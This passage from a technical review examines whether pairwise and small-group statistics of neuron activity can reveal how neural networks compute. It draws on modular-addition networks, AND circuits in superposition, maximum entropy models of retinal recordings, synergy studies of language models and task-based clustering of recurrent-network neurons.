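Over all inputs, the activations of any two of the nine neurons correlate at −0.35 if the neurons differ in one phase and at 0.1 if they differ in both. Neurons with different frequencies have a correlation of exactly zero. Someone who recorded only activations could therefore use a full table of pairwise correlations to sort the neurons into frequency groups, although a single correlation of 0.1 would look unimportant on its own.

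However, the activations don't show what a group computes. Changing the output weights from cos(wc + p + q) to cos(wc + p − q) makes the network subtract, because the same cancellation then leaves (9/2)·cos(w(a − b − c)). The hidden neurons behave identically in both networks, so no statistic of their activity, whether it involves two neurons or all nine, can distinguish addition from subtraction.

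Including the output weights helps. The table below gives the fraction of the variance sent to the output that comes from the wanted term. With random phases and N neurons, this fraction averages N/(N + 8), the formula for the thinly spread signal in section 2 with a² = 1/8.

| Neurons of one frequency | Random phases, on average | Best choice from the nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
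| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 67% |
| 9 | 53% | 100% |
| 100 | 93% | – |

The 67% comes from a triplet such as the three neurons with p = q. Their contributions add up to

3cos²(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b − c)).

If m is a prime greater than 2, the squared factor is never zero, so these three neurons get every sum right on their own. The correct answer's lead over the others becomes very small when w(a − b) is close to half a cycle. A triplet can therefore carry out the whole computation, which is not apparent from any pair of the nine neurons. But only 3 of the 84 possible triplets leave only a rescaled version of the wanted term, and identifying them requires knowing which term is wanted.

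Three more neurons, with the same values of p but q = p + π, remove the weak spot by contributing the same expression with sin² in place of cos². Since the two squares add up to 1, the six neurons together give exactly 3cos(w(a + b − c)). Nine neurons make the cancellation easy to see, but the task requires fewer.

### Groups in trained networks

Networks do learn weights like these: Gromov found that, after training, the phase of a neuron's output weights was close to the sum of its two input phases. His trained networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than hand-built ones with random phases. He attributes this to training, which adjusts the phases so that they cancel better. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that helps explain why the pattern is so common. For the squaring network with at least 4(m −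 1) neurons, any solution that maximises the margin (the lead of the correct answer over the runner-up) uses every frequency and consists of single-frequency neurons whose phases match in this way.

The number of neurons that share a frequency depends on the training. In *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, Tian (2024) trained squaring networks with 512 neurons on moduli of 23, 71 and 127. Most frequencies ended up with four or six active neurons, and around 95% of these groups matched solutions that Tian had constructed algebraically, including the six-neuron one above. Tian also proved that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours small groups. In a smaller network, removing the part of the training loss that penalises the terms in 2a and 2b left exactly three neurons per frequency.

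Each four-neuron group has a constant bias toward some answers, which a six-neuron group at another frequency cancels with small additions to its own output weights. Even a perfectly isolated four-neuron group would therefore make an error that the full network doesn't.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a network with many more neurons per frequency. It had 512 ReLU neurons for m = 23, or about 47 for each of the 11 frequencies. The phases within a group were spread almost evenly around the circle, and all neurons had similar strength. The two inputs shared the same weights, so p always equalled q, as in the triplet above. The paper proves that, in the squaring version, evenly spread phases cancel everything except the true peak and two false ones, at c = 2a and c = 2b. Above a common baseline, each false peak is half as high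 as the true one, so the correct answer still has the highest output.

They also tested whether the algebra of squares applies to ReLU neurons. Replacing the ReLU after training with the absolute value or the square left accuracy at 100%. Replacing it with x or x³ reduced accuracy to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers. The computation therefore depends on the part of the ReLU that, like the square, treats x and −x alike.

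In the theory of He, Wang and colleagues, which assumes small initial weights, neurons form such even groups without coordinating, because each develops independently early in training. All frequencies grow within a neuron, and the one that starts with the largest weights and best-matched phases comes to dominate. The phases end up spread out because they were random at the start. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) report the same grouping by frequency and spread of phases in generalised versions of the task.

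These frequency groups are a form of unit-level modularity, in which each group handles one internal part of the computation used for every sum. Removing a group removes one cosine from every score, which narrows the correct answer's lead on all sums without destroying the network's ability to do any particular kind of sum. A researcher who looked for modules by checking which inputs each neuron helps with would probably miss these groups.

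### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues opened the layer that earlier work had left unexplained, in transformers that add modulo 59. These transformers average their representations of a and b, so a ReLU neuron with phase p receives cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2 + p). The size of the first factor is the same for every neuron in a frequency group and can be set aside. What remains, multiplied by an output weight of cos(wc + 2p), depends on the neuron only through p. If there were a neuron for every possible phase, the sum over neurons would be an integral:

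∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + p))·cos(wc + 2p) dp = (2/3)·cos(w(a + b − c)),

with p running once around the circle.

A real group has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. Each rectangle's height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase, and its width depends on the size of the neuron's weights. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, 512 neurons covered four frequencies, and neighbouring phases were about 0.05 radians apart. The sum of the rectangles differed from the integral by 3 to 5%. A pair of neurons supplies only two of more than a hundred rectangles, so it reveals almost nothing about the total area.

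The paper also proves, using only the weights, that the error is at most 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency. The proof avoids running the network on every input, because a list of all inputs and outputs explains nothing. These bounds are far above the true error, but any bound below 100% shows that the explanation accounts for some of the network's behavior. Of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In 54 of those 100, the phases passed a test for even spacing.

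The integral predicts that scores shrink by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, but a formula without this factor fitted the scores better, explaining 98% of their variance instead of 86%. The difference arose because most neurons carry a second, much weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave is easy to dismiss in any single neuron, but the sum of these waves across neurons supports the correct answer exactly where the factor is near zero. Labelling each neuron with only its strongest frequency would therefore group the neurons correctly but predict the wrong scores.

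*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examined what the standard account leaves unexplained in networks that add modulo 31. The unexplained part correlated at only 0.235 between networks with different initial weights, which is little evidence of a second computation that they all share.

### Many ANDs in few neurons

In modular addition, every neuron's contribution contains interference on every input, which cancels only when the contributions are summed. Pairs and triplets reveal more when interference is rare. A layer might receive m features, each either 0 or 1, and have to compute the AND of every pair. A single ReLU neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Computing every AND this way would take 499,500 neurons when m = 1,000.

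*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that far fewer neurons suffice if only a few features are active at a time. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each neuron reads each feature with probability 5%, and each subtracts 1 before the ReLU. A neuron then reads about 50 features and responds whenever any two of them are active, so on its own it looks polysemantic. But about 25 neurons read both feature 1 and feature 2. All 25 respond when both features are active, so averaging their activations recovers the AND.

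When features 1 and 3 are active and feature 2 is not, the average should be zero, but on average 1.25 of the 25 neurons are also connected to feature 3 and respond, which raises it to 0.05. The scheme therefore requires that two features share enough neurons to average over and that three features share very few. Hänni and colleagues choose the connection probability so that, in a layer of width d, two features share on the order of log⁴m neurons while three share log⁶m/√d. The error shrinks as the layer widens, and the necessary width grows only as a power of log m. If the features arrive already in superposition, their theorem requires a width of about √m (the abstract gives m^(2/3)).

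The same paper shows that one can also read out every AND of two features approximately from a layer with random, untrained weights. The readout gives a neuron a positive weight if its input weights for the two features have the same sign, and a negative weight if they don't. Being able to decode an AND from a layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there, or that any later layer uses it.

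### Reading the codes from the weights

A network that needs only some of the ANDs can give each one its own set of neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call this feature channel coding. In their introductory example, the code for "x3 and x6" consists of neurons 4 and 10. Both inputs have a weight of 1 to those two neurons and 0 to the rest, and each neuron computes the AND by itself. The sets for other ANDs may share a neuron with this one, as long as the overlap is small.

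The code is visible in the weights. Each input has a column of weights, one for each neuron, and two inputs that the network combines have positive weights for the same neurons. In several small networks trained on logical formulas, both the codes and the formulas could be recovered from the signs of the weights alone, without recording any activations. Such patterns also appeared much more often than chance would produce. When a formula became too large for its codes to fit into the layer, accuracy fell sharply.

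Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 neurons, and each input has positive weights to 10 neurons. Two unrelated inputs share one of these neurons on average, and they share seven or more in fewer than one in a million cases. An overlap of seven or more between two inputs' columns of weights, compared across the whole layer, is therefore decisive evidence that the inputs are related, even with 4,950 possible pairs.

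Small groups of neurons can also be informative here. For three neurons picked in advance, the expected number of input pairs that connect to all three by chance is about 0.003, so finding one would be strong evidence of a code. For two neurons the expected number is 0.4, so finding one would be unremarkable. Finding such a triplet by searching the layer would also be unremarkable, because the layer has 161,700 triplets and about 440 such coincidences would occur by chance.

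This works better than in modular addition because every neuron in a code computes the complete AND. The other neurons repeat that computation, which averages out errors. In the addition network, each neuron in a group has a different phase, and the computation depends on those differences.

### The case of factual recall

Looking up a fact seems close to computing an AND. To recall a fact about Michael Jordan, a language model first has to combine his first name and surname, since neither identifies him on its own. In 2023 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to explain this process neuron by neuron in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. The team used prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

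The team chose to study facts because it expected to find superposition there. A model benefits from storing as many facts as possible, probably more than it has neurons, and facts about different people rarely interfere because the model seldom has to recall two people at the same word. The team wanted to work out how neurons that are each involved in many facts could together retrieve the right one.

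The researchers located the process. Early attention layers bring the parts of the name together at its last word. The blocks of neurons in layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a representation from which a weighted sum can recover the sport. But the researchers could not assign the lookup to particular neurons, or even to one layer. Cutting the connections between the layers disrupted the result, so the layers weren't simply repeating the same work in parallel. The team found no meaningful intermediate steps inside these layers. Smaller experiments with networks that memorised arbitrary labels for pairs of integers also gave negative results.

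These layers may have little structure to find, because no rule generates the sports of 1,500 athletes from their names. Any full account of the lookup has to contain something close to the list itself. By contrast, one short formula generates all 3,481 entries of the addition table modulo 59, which gives the neurons a rule to implement. The team's best guess was that the layers act as a lookup table without further interpretable structure, though it could not rule out that it had missed some.

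Later work on ANDs weakens the inference that a mechanism for looking up an arbitrary list will be unreadable. The formulas that Adler and colleagues recovered from weights were also arbitrary, yet the codes were readable. But their networks were much easier to examine. Most had a single hidden layer, and each input had its own line, whereas the lookup in Pythia runs through several layers and starts from names that are already spread over many neurons. Adler and colleagues have begun to study a case closer to Pythia's by adding a layer that mixes the inputs before they reach the neurons, but they describe the results as limited. The construction by Hänni and colleagues shows that a layer can compute many ANDs from inputs in superposition, but it does not show that Pythia computes them that way.

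The DeepMind team recommended treating the early layers as a black box and studying the representations they produce. One of its members later called the results fairly negative and suggested transcoders, wider and sparser substitutes trained to imitate a layer. Adler and colleagues object that a substitute only approximates the layer and may leave out part of what it does, so they prefer to work from the network's own weights.

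## Whether pairwise statistics of activity predict the whole population

Researchers rarely know a trained network's algorithm, but they can record its activity. Section 2 left open how much they lose by measuring that activity only in pairs. They can miss all of its structure, as can happen when an even number of four neurons is always active. To find out how much is lost in practice, neuroscientists have built models of whole populations from their pairwise statistics and compared the models' predictions with recordings.

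### The least structured model that fits every pair

A recording is divided into short time windows, and σi is +1 if neuron i is active in a window and −1 if it is silent. N neurons then have 2ᴺ possible patterns. Many probability distributions over these patterns usually have the same means and pairwise correlations. The pairwise maximum entropy model is the one with the highest entropy, or the most randomness. Any other choice would add a dependence that the means and correlations don't justify.

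The model always has the form

P(σ1, …, σN) = (1/Z)·exp(Σ hiσi + Σ Jijσiσj),

where the second sum runs over all pairs and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number hi describes neuron i's own tendency to be active, and Jij describes the interaction between neurons i and j. To fit the model, one adjusts these numbers until it reproduces every measured mean and correlation. Ten neurons require 55 numbers, whereas a full list of pattern probabilities requires 1,023.

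An interaction in this model differs from a correlation, since two neurons can correlate through a third, as in section 2. *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* reports two retinal cells that had almost no interaction (J = −0.02) but correlated at 0.11 through a third cell. Another pair had a positive interaction of 0.13 but no clear correlation, because their interactions with a third cell had opposite signs and cancelled the effect.

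The usual score compares three entropies. S1 is the entropy of a model that matches only the means and treats the neurons as independent, S2 is the entropy of the pairwise model, and S is the true entropy. The score is

(S1 − S2) / (S1 − S),

the share of all dependence in the population that the pairs account for. Three copies of one fair bit have S1 = 3 and S2 = S = 1, so they score 100%. Two fair bits and their XOR have S1 = S2 = 3 and S = 2, so they score zero.

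### Forty cells in a salamander's retina

The same study recorded 40 output cells of a salamander's retina as it responded to films of natural scenes, and divided the activity into 20-millisecond windows. Ninety percent of the pairwise correlations were between −0.02 and 0.1. Although these correlations are weak, a model that treats the cells as independent fails badly for the population. It predicts that ten of the 40 cells would fire in the same window once every three weeks, but they did so several times a minute.

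The pairwise model removed most of this discrepancy. Across 250 groups of ten cells, it captured about 90% of the dependence, and in the group shown in detail it predicted the rates of common patterns to within 10%. A model in which the film drives each cell separately and the cells have no other connection did worse than the pairwise model in 232 of the 250 groups, even though it had about 10,000 parameters instead of 55.

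Almost any single correlation in the retina looks negligible, but the 45 correlations within a group of ten predict most of its collective behavior.

### Why small groups almost always fit

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, showed that a pairwise model's high score on a small group of neurons may be no guide to its score on a large one. Suppose ten independent neurons are each active in 1% of time windows. Then about 9% of windows contain one active neuron, 0.4% contain two, and only 0.01% contain three, so a model that gets the rates and the pairs right has almost no room for error.

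Let r be the average probability that a neuron is active in a window. As long as N·r is small compared with 1, the share of dependence that the pairwise model misses is approximately

c·(N − 2)·r,

where c depends only on the correlations among pairs and triplets. This holds for almost any true distribution, including ones with strong higher-order interactions. The missed share grows in a straight line at first, and what happens later depends on interactions that small groups hardly reveal. If the 10% that the model missed in groups of ten retinal cells kept growing at this rate, it would pass 100% at 82 cells. That is impossible, so the growth must slow down somewhere, but the small groups don't show where.

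The crossover comes when about one neuron is active per window. Roudi and colleagues calculated that the retina study had about 0.35 active neurons per window, and that two other studies had between 0.06 and 0.4. They make an exception for a study of primate retina in which cells interacted only with their immediate neighbors, because each cell's number of neighbors stays the same as the population grows.

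They also reject one of the retina study's extrapolations. The total dependence grew roughly with the square of the number of cells, which suggested that about 200 cells would be close to freezing into a few patterns. But if the curve is extended that far, the population's entropy peaks at about 100 cells and then falls. Adding a neuron can't reduce the entropy of the neurons already recorded, so the curve must stop being valid before then.

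Shorter time windows automatically improve the pairwise model's score, because fewer neurons are active in each. But neighboring windows then depend on one another, which the model ignores. Artificial networks would have a similar problem if a researcher had to choose the activation above which a neuron counts as active, since a higher threshold would make activity rarer and the pairwise model look better. At 1% activity, a group of ten neurons has an average of 0.1 active at once, well below the crossover, whereas a layer of 4,096 has about 41.

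### What changes at a hundred neurons

*Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* used a larger recording from the salamander retina to fit pairwise models to groups of up to 120 cells. The score can't be computed directly at this size, since 100 cells have about 10³⁰ possible activity patterns, so the researchers tested particular predictions instead. At 100 cells, the pairwise model's estimate of the probability that every cell is silent was off by nearly a factor of three. Its predicted triplet correlations were in roughly the right order, but it overestimated the positive ones and failed to predict the clearly negative ones.

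The researchers also required the pairwise model to match how often exactly K of the cells are active together, for every K. This added about 100 parameters, whereas an interaction for every triplet would have added 161,700. Matching these counts roughly halved the errors in the triplet correlations, even though a count doesn't identify which cells are active. Most of what the pairs had missed was therefore a property of the population as a whole, and describing it triplet by triplet would have been very inefficient.

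The extended model was still not exact, and many of its predictions can't be checked for individual patterns. In the 120-cell recording, about 118,000 of the 127,000 distinct patterns occurred only once, which is too few times to estimate their probabilities reliably. The researchers could only check whether the model predicted the right overall mix of common and rare patterns, and it did for about 90% of the observed states.

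Lynn (2025), in *Simple low-dimensional computations explain variability in neuronal activity*, asked the narrower question of how well one can predict a single neuron's activity from its separate relations with other neurons. The maximum entropy prediction is a weighted sum of the other neurons' activities passed through an S-shaped function, which is the same computation a standard artificial neuron performs. In 1,485 cells from a mouse hippocampus, the best single input explained 17% of the median cell's variability. Fifteen inputs explained half, and a complete model with 214 inputs explained over 90%. Results in the visual cortex were similar, but in the roundworm *C. elegans* the model explained only 62%.

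Even the best two or three neurons would therefore have predicted little about a typical mouse cell. Because the wiring was unknown, Lynn selected the inputs by how well they predict the cell, so the model identifies informative neurons, which may not be the ones that drive it.

### Which inputs produce higher-order structure

Artificial neurons can be wired and driven in ways that retinal cells are not, so it matters why the pairwise model works in the retina. Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2010), in *When Do Microcircuits Produce Beyond-Pairwise Correlations?*, simulated three identical cells, each of which adds up its inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Write pk for the probability that a particular set of k cells fires and the others don't. The pairwise model is exact when

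p3/p0 = (p2/p1)³.

In the XOR example, the distance from the pairwise model can reach 1 bit. When the three cells shared an input with a single-peaked distribution, the distance never exceeded 0.02 bits, and it stayed below 0.004 bits when that distribution was bell-shaped. With an input that was either on or off, the distance was at most 0.09 bits. Excitatory connections among the cells raised the maximum for single-peaked inputs three- to fivefold, or somewhat more, but it remained far below 1 bit.

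The largest effect came from a circuit of three cells in which each pair shared one on-off input and no input reached all three. A cell fired only when both of its inputs were on. If any two cells fire, all three inputs must be on, so the third cell fires too. The circuit therefore never has exactly two cells firing, and its distance from the pairwise model can exceed 0.5 bits. Inputs shared by only two cells can thus produce a strong three-way dependence, even though an input shared by all three can produce almost purely pairwise statistics.

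Barreiro and colleagues then modeled a type of primate retinal cell in detail. The circuitry before the cell filters the light signal so that the distribution of the cell's input has a single peak for a wide range of stimuli, which explains why pairwise models do well there. This gives little reason to expect the same success in artificial networks. A feature that is absent from most inputs and strong in the rest resembles the on-off case, and neurons that compute ANDs of such features, as in section 3, resemble the last circuit.

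### What a good fit says about the mechanism

A pairwise model can also succeed when every interaction in the network is of higher order. Merchan and Nemenman (2015), in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models*, show this with a chain of XORs. Let x1 and x2 be independent fair bits, and let

x3 = x1 XOR x2,  x4 = x2 XOR x3,  x5 = x2 XOR x4.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x4 = x1, and the third then gives x5 = x3. Two of the three XORs therefore reduce to equalities, which a table of pairs captures perfectly, so the five bits score 2/3. If every further neuron computes the XOR of two earlier ones that aren't copies of each other, N neurons score (N − 3)/(N − 2). Twelve such neurons would score 90%, the same as the groups of retinal cells, even though neurons in this network interact only through three-way XORs.

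Merchan and Nemenman found a similar effect in thousands of random networks of up to 22 units with only three-way or only four-way interactions. The pairwise model's error almost never exceeded 0.3 bits per unit. The error was smallest when the interactions confined the network to relatively few patterns, because many pairs of units then correlate strongly by chance, and the model can use these correlations in place of the true interactions.

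Supporters of pairwise models don't claim to have found the mechanism either. Bialek and Ranganathan (2007), in *Rediscovering the power of pairwise interactions*, write that there is no hope of the pairwise description being "microscopically exact". They regard its success as a hint that the system is simpler than it might have been. In their best example, biologists generated new amino acid sequences that reproduced the pairwise correlations within a protein family but ignored all higher-order ones, and experiments showed that proteins made this way worked. Pairwise correlations can therefore contain enough information to build a functioning system, even if they don't explain how it works.

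Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a fully understood processor with 3,510 transistors, as it started up video games. They treated each switch from off to on as a spike and examined 64 transistors during *Space Invaders*. Most pairs were very weakly correlated, yet a shuffling test showed that the number of transistors switching together was very different from what independent transistors would produce.

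The chip and the retina both showed weak pairwise correlations and strong collective ones, so an engineered machine can produce this combination too. The chip consists of logic gates arranged into registers, an adder and an instruction decoder, and the correlations reveal none of these parts. Jonas and Kording tested only for independence and did not report fitting a pairwise model, so their results don't show whether such a model would predict the transistors' activity well.

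Even a perfect model of the activity would not determine which function the network computes, because it would fit the addition and subtraction networks in section 3 equally well.

### Synergy and redundancy

A different approach measures what neurons tell us about some target y, such as a later neuron or the correct answer. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two neurons x1 and x2 have about y into four non-negative parts: redundant information R, which either neuron provides alone; unique information U1 and U2, which only one of them provides; and synergistic information S, which requires both. The mutual information I must satisfy

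I(x1; y) = R + U1,

I(x2; y) = R + U2,

I(x1, x2; y) = R + U1 + U2 + S.

If y is the XOR of two fair bits, R, U1 and U2 must all be zero, and S is 1 bit. If x1, x2 and y are copies of the same bit, the whole bit is redundant. For most other functions, the three equations allow a range of answers (section 2). The next table compares XOR and copying with AND. Its fourth column gives the O-information from section 2, which measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy.

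| Relation | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy (bits) | O-information (bits) | Pairwise maximum entropy model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies of a bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | Exact |
| y = x1 XOR x2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Misses all dependence |
| y = x1 AND x2 | 0 to 0.31 | 0.19 to 0.50 | −0.19 | Exact |

An AND gate contains synergy under every version of the decomposition, yet the pairwise model describes it perfectly, so synergy doesn't imply a higher-order interaction. Synergy means that one has to observe both inputs to predict the output fully. Fitting the pairwise model tests whether the relations among pairs are enough to reconstruct the joint distribution of all three variables.

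### Synergy in language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measured synergy in four open language models. Its units were attention heads, which move information between words, rather than individual neurons. In one model the units were experts, which are blocks of neurons that the model uses selectively. Decomposing the information among all units at once is infeasible, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains, so the synergy study decomposed the information in every pair, using a version of the method for signals that change over time. It then combined each unit's pairwise results into a rank from redundant to synergistic. The resulting "synergistic core" was absent from networks with random weights, so training must have produced it.

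To find out whether the core matters, the researchers added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads. This lowered scores on a test of mathematics problems much more than adding noise to randomly chosen heads did, and adding noise to the most redundant heads did the least harm. This shows that the ranking picks out important heads, but not that they matter because of how they combine, since a head could rank as synergistic and also be important individually. The table of pairs would also miss information that only three or more heads carry jointly.

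Comparing the effects of removing units separately and together tests more directly how they combine. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did this for all 45 pairs among ten attention heads in a known circuit. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The study replaced heads' outputs with their averages and divided the effects into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Three heads that had almost no effect individually contributed substantially in pairs. The strongest synergy, 0.383 against a redundancy of 0.003, was between heads that continue repeated patterns and heads that suppress the repeated name.

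Evidence from triplets is weaker. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examined the first-layer heads of two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT. Its score for a pair is the mutual information, which is never negative, so the positive values for all pairs were guaranteed. Triplet scores were negative, which the paper interprets as redundancy. Three copies of a bit do give a negative score, because the pairwise values add up to 3 bits while the total dependence is only 2. But nearly all BERT pairs had the same value, 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. If there were 500 samples and no output ever repeated, an estimate based on counting would give that value for any two heads and would also make every triplet look redundant. The negative triplet scores may therefore reflect the estimation method.

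"Synergy" can also mean something different when researchers measure damage instead of information. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed eight triplets of features from a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing all three features together did less damage than the sum of the separate removals in 94.1% of the measured effects, and more in only 0.14%. The paper concludes that the model contains no logic gates that need several features at once.

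That conclusion doesn't follow, because an AND gate would produce the same result. Removing either input switches the gate off, so removing both does no further damage, and the joint effect is half the sum of the separate ones. If both inputs start out missing, restoring one has no effect, but restoring both recovers the full output. The same gate can therefore appear redundant or synergistic, depending on whether one removes parts from a working network or adds them to a disabled one.

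## Finding groups of neurons by their tuning and their weights

A model can predict a population's activity well without dividing the population into parts. One way to look for parts is to compare each pair of neurons, by what drives them or by how they connect, and see whether the neurons fall into groups. This requires a baseline, because a clustering algorithm will return groups from almost any data.

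### Sorting neurons by task

In 2019, a team at New York University trained recurrent networks to perform 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. The neurons in a recurrent network feed back into one another, so the network can hold information over time. Some tasks required a response toward a stimulus or directly away from it, and others required comparing two stimuli, sometimes across a delay. Each network had 256 neurons, and a separate input for each task signalled which one to perform.

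The team measured a neuron's involvement in a task by its task variance (TV). One runs the task with many different stimuli, computes the variance of the neuron's activity across them at each moment, and averages over time. For tasks A and B, the fractional task variance of neuron i is

FTVi(A, B) = (TVi(A) − TVi(B)) / (TVi(A) + TVi(B)).

A value of +1 means that the stimuli affect the neuron only in task A, −1 means only in task B, and 0 means equally in both. The measure doesn't depend on which stimuli the neuron prefers, so two neurons with opposite preferences can end up in the same group even if their activities are negatively correlated.

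The result does depend on the choice of coordinates. In the two-neuron layer from section 1, suppose that only a varies in task A and only b varies in task B. Both neurons then have a task variance of σ²/2 in each task, and an FTV of 0. If the layer had h1 = a and h2 = b instead, the FTVs would be +1 and −1. To check whether the groups depended on the neuron axes, the team randomly rotated the activities of its trained networks and recomputed the FTVs. The distributions changed clearly, so the groups were specific to those axes.

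The team listed each neuron's 20 task variances, scaled the list so that its largest entry was 1, and grouped the neurons with k-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. The best-separated solution for one network had about 15 groups, many of which served a process that several tasks share. For example, one group specialized in responding away from the stimulus, and another took part in comparing two stimuli, with or without a delay between them.

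The clearest case was a pair of tasks in which every stimulus had two properties, comparable to motion and colour, and the network had to judge one and ignore the other. The FTV distribution had peaks near +1, −1 and 0. Removing the group near +1 made the network fail only the first task, and removing the group near −1 made it fail only the second. Removing the shared group near 0 harmed all the comparison tasks. The weights explained this double dissociation. Each specialized group excites itself, inhibits the other, and sends its output to the shared group, while the input that signals one task silences the group for the other.

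Later studies used similar measures. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* computed each unit's variance in separate periods of a task and found one group of units for immediate responses and another for responses from memory. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applied fractional task variance to 20 networks and then silenced whole groups of units in one network. Language models have no short list of tasks, so researchers have grouped their neurons by estimated effect on the output instead (section 6).

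The groups also depend on the order of training. When the New York team trained networks on one task after another, with a method that protects the weights important for earlier tasks, most neurons served both of the tasks with two properties. The FTV values from recordings of the frontal cortex of monkeys doing similar tasks also formed a single broad peak. Noise weakens this comparison because it adds variance in both tasks and pulls the FTV toward zero. The recordings were noisy enough that the team had to merge 36 stimulus conditions into four.

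### Testing for groups against random mixing

The New York team's procedure could not report that a network had no groups, because the smallest number it considered was two. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, designed tests that can. One of them, PAIRS, represents each neuron as a vector of its responses under different conditions, usually after PCA has reduced the vectors to a few dimensions. For every neuron, one finds the few others whose vectors point in the most similar directions and averages the angles to them. The median over all neurons, θdata, is then compared with the same quantity for random Gaussian vectors, θrandom:

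PAIRS = (θrandom − θdata) / θrandom.

The index is about 0 for randomly mixed responses and approaches 1 when every neuron has near-identical neighbours. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reports an index between 0.67 and 0.70 for 2,380 cells in eight dimensions, so the angles between neighbours were about a third of those in random data. A single close pair would have been weak evidence of clustering, because these cells form 2.8 million pairs, and more than 200 of those pairs would lie within 20 degrees of each other if the cells' directions were random.

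Unequal variance can look like groups in a test against a plain Gaussian null. Suppose the response vectors lie in a plane and come from a single Gaussian cloud three times as wide along one axis as the other. Two thirds of the vectors then point within 30 degrees of the long axis (in either direction), compared with one third for a round cloud. Neighbouring vectors are therefore closer in direction than in the round cloud, although there are no groups. Unequal variance could explain some of the result in orbitofrontal cortex.

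Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, used a corrected test, ePAIRS, which draws the random vectors from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the data. They concluded that each type of neuron encodes a single decision variable, contrary to the view that neurons in frontal cortex mix variables at random. A positive ePAIRS result shows that neurons lie closer together than their covariance explains. Separate groups would cause this, but so could a continuous distribution that is denser in some directions.

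Two studies of the same brain area can also reach different results. Raposo's team found no categories of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats that made decisions using several senses. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* applied ePAIRS to posterior parietal and medial prefrontal cortex and found clear departures from random mixing in both. It represented each neuron as a vector of its responses to four sequences of two stimuli, each over four periods of the task. The two results need not conflict, because groups of neurons that respond differently in one task may respond alike in another.

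A negative result means only that the neurons do not cluster in the responses measured. Suppose a large layer carries eight independent signals along eight perpendicular directions chosen at random. Each neuron's weights on the signals are then approximately Gaussian, as in the null distribution, so PAIRS gives about zero. Yet removing any one signal would not affect the rest. Similarly, Raposo and colleagues found that activity in rats varied along different dimensions during decision and movement, even though the neurons formed no categories. Section 7 describes networks with tanh neurons that separate their functions by subspace in this way.

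### Which tasks need groups

To test whether a network needs its groups of neurons, Dubreuil and colleagues (2022) built new networks from trained ones. The trained networks were recurrent, and their connections consisted of a few simple patterns, so a short list of numbers described each neuron: its weights from the inputs, its weight to the output, and its entries in the connection patterns. Each neuron was then a point in a space with one axis per number. The researchers fitted a single Gaussian to all the points, drew new neurons from it, and tested the resulting network.

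This resampling preserves the covariances between the numbers but destroys any groups. The new networks could still make simple decisions, combine evidence from two senses, and compare a stimulus with one held in memory. They failed when a context cue determined which evidence was relevant, and when they had to report whether two successive stimuli matched. Drawing the neurons from several Gaussians, one for each group, restored performance on those two tasks.

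The context task shows why one Gaussian population is not enough. Suppose a neuron receives x = ua + vb + c, where a and b are two signals, u and v are its weights for them, and c is its input from the context cue. It sends φ(x) to the output with weight n, where φ is the nonlinearity. If u, v, c and n are jointly Gaussian across neurons, with mean zero, then the average contribution to the output is

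(average slope of φ) × (a·cov(n, u) + b·cov(n, v) + cov(n, c)).

The cue can change the average slope and add a constant, but the slope multiplies both signals equally, so the cue cannot make the output depend more on a and less on b. With two groups, the cue can push one group into a flat part of φ, where changes in the input have no effect, and leave the other group responsive. The New York team's networks used the same kind of solution. Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, also link modular structure to tasks of this type.

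The pairwise statistics in the formula are covariances between two weights of the same neuron, computed across the whole population. Two or three neurons would be too few to estimate them, or to show whether describing the population takes one Gaussian or several.

### When training should produce groups

The New York team varied the activation function, the architecture, the initial weights and two penalties across 256 networks. The activation function mattered most. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smoothed ReLU, had more than five groups. About 80% of those with tanh or a rectified tanh, which replaces negative outputs with zero, had two groups, the minimum the procedure allowed.

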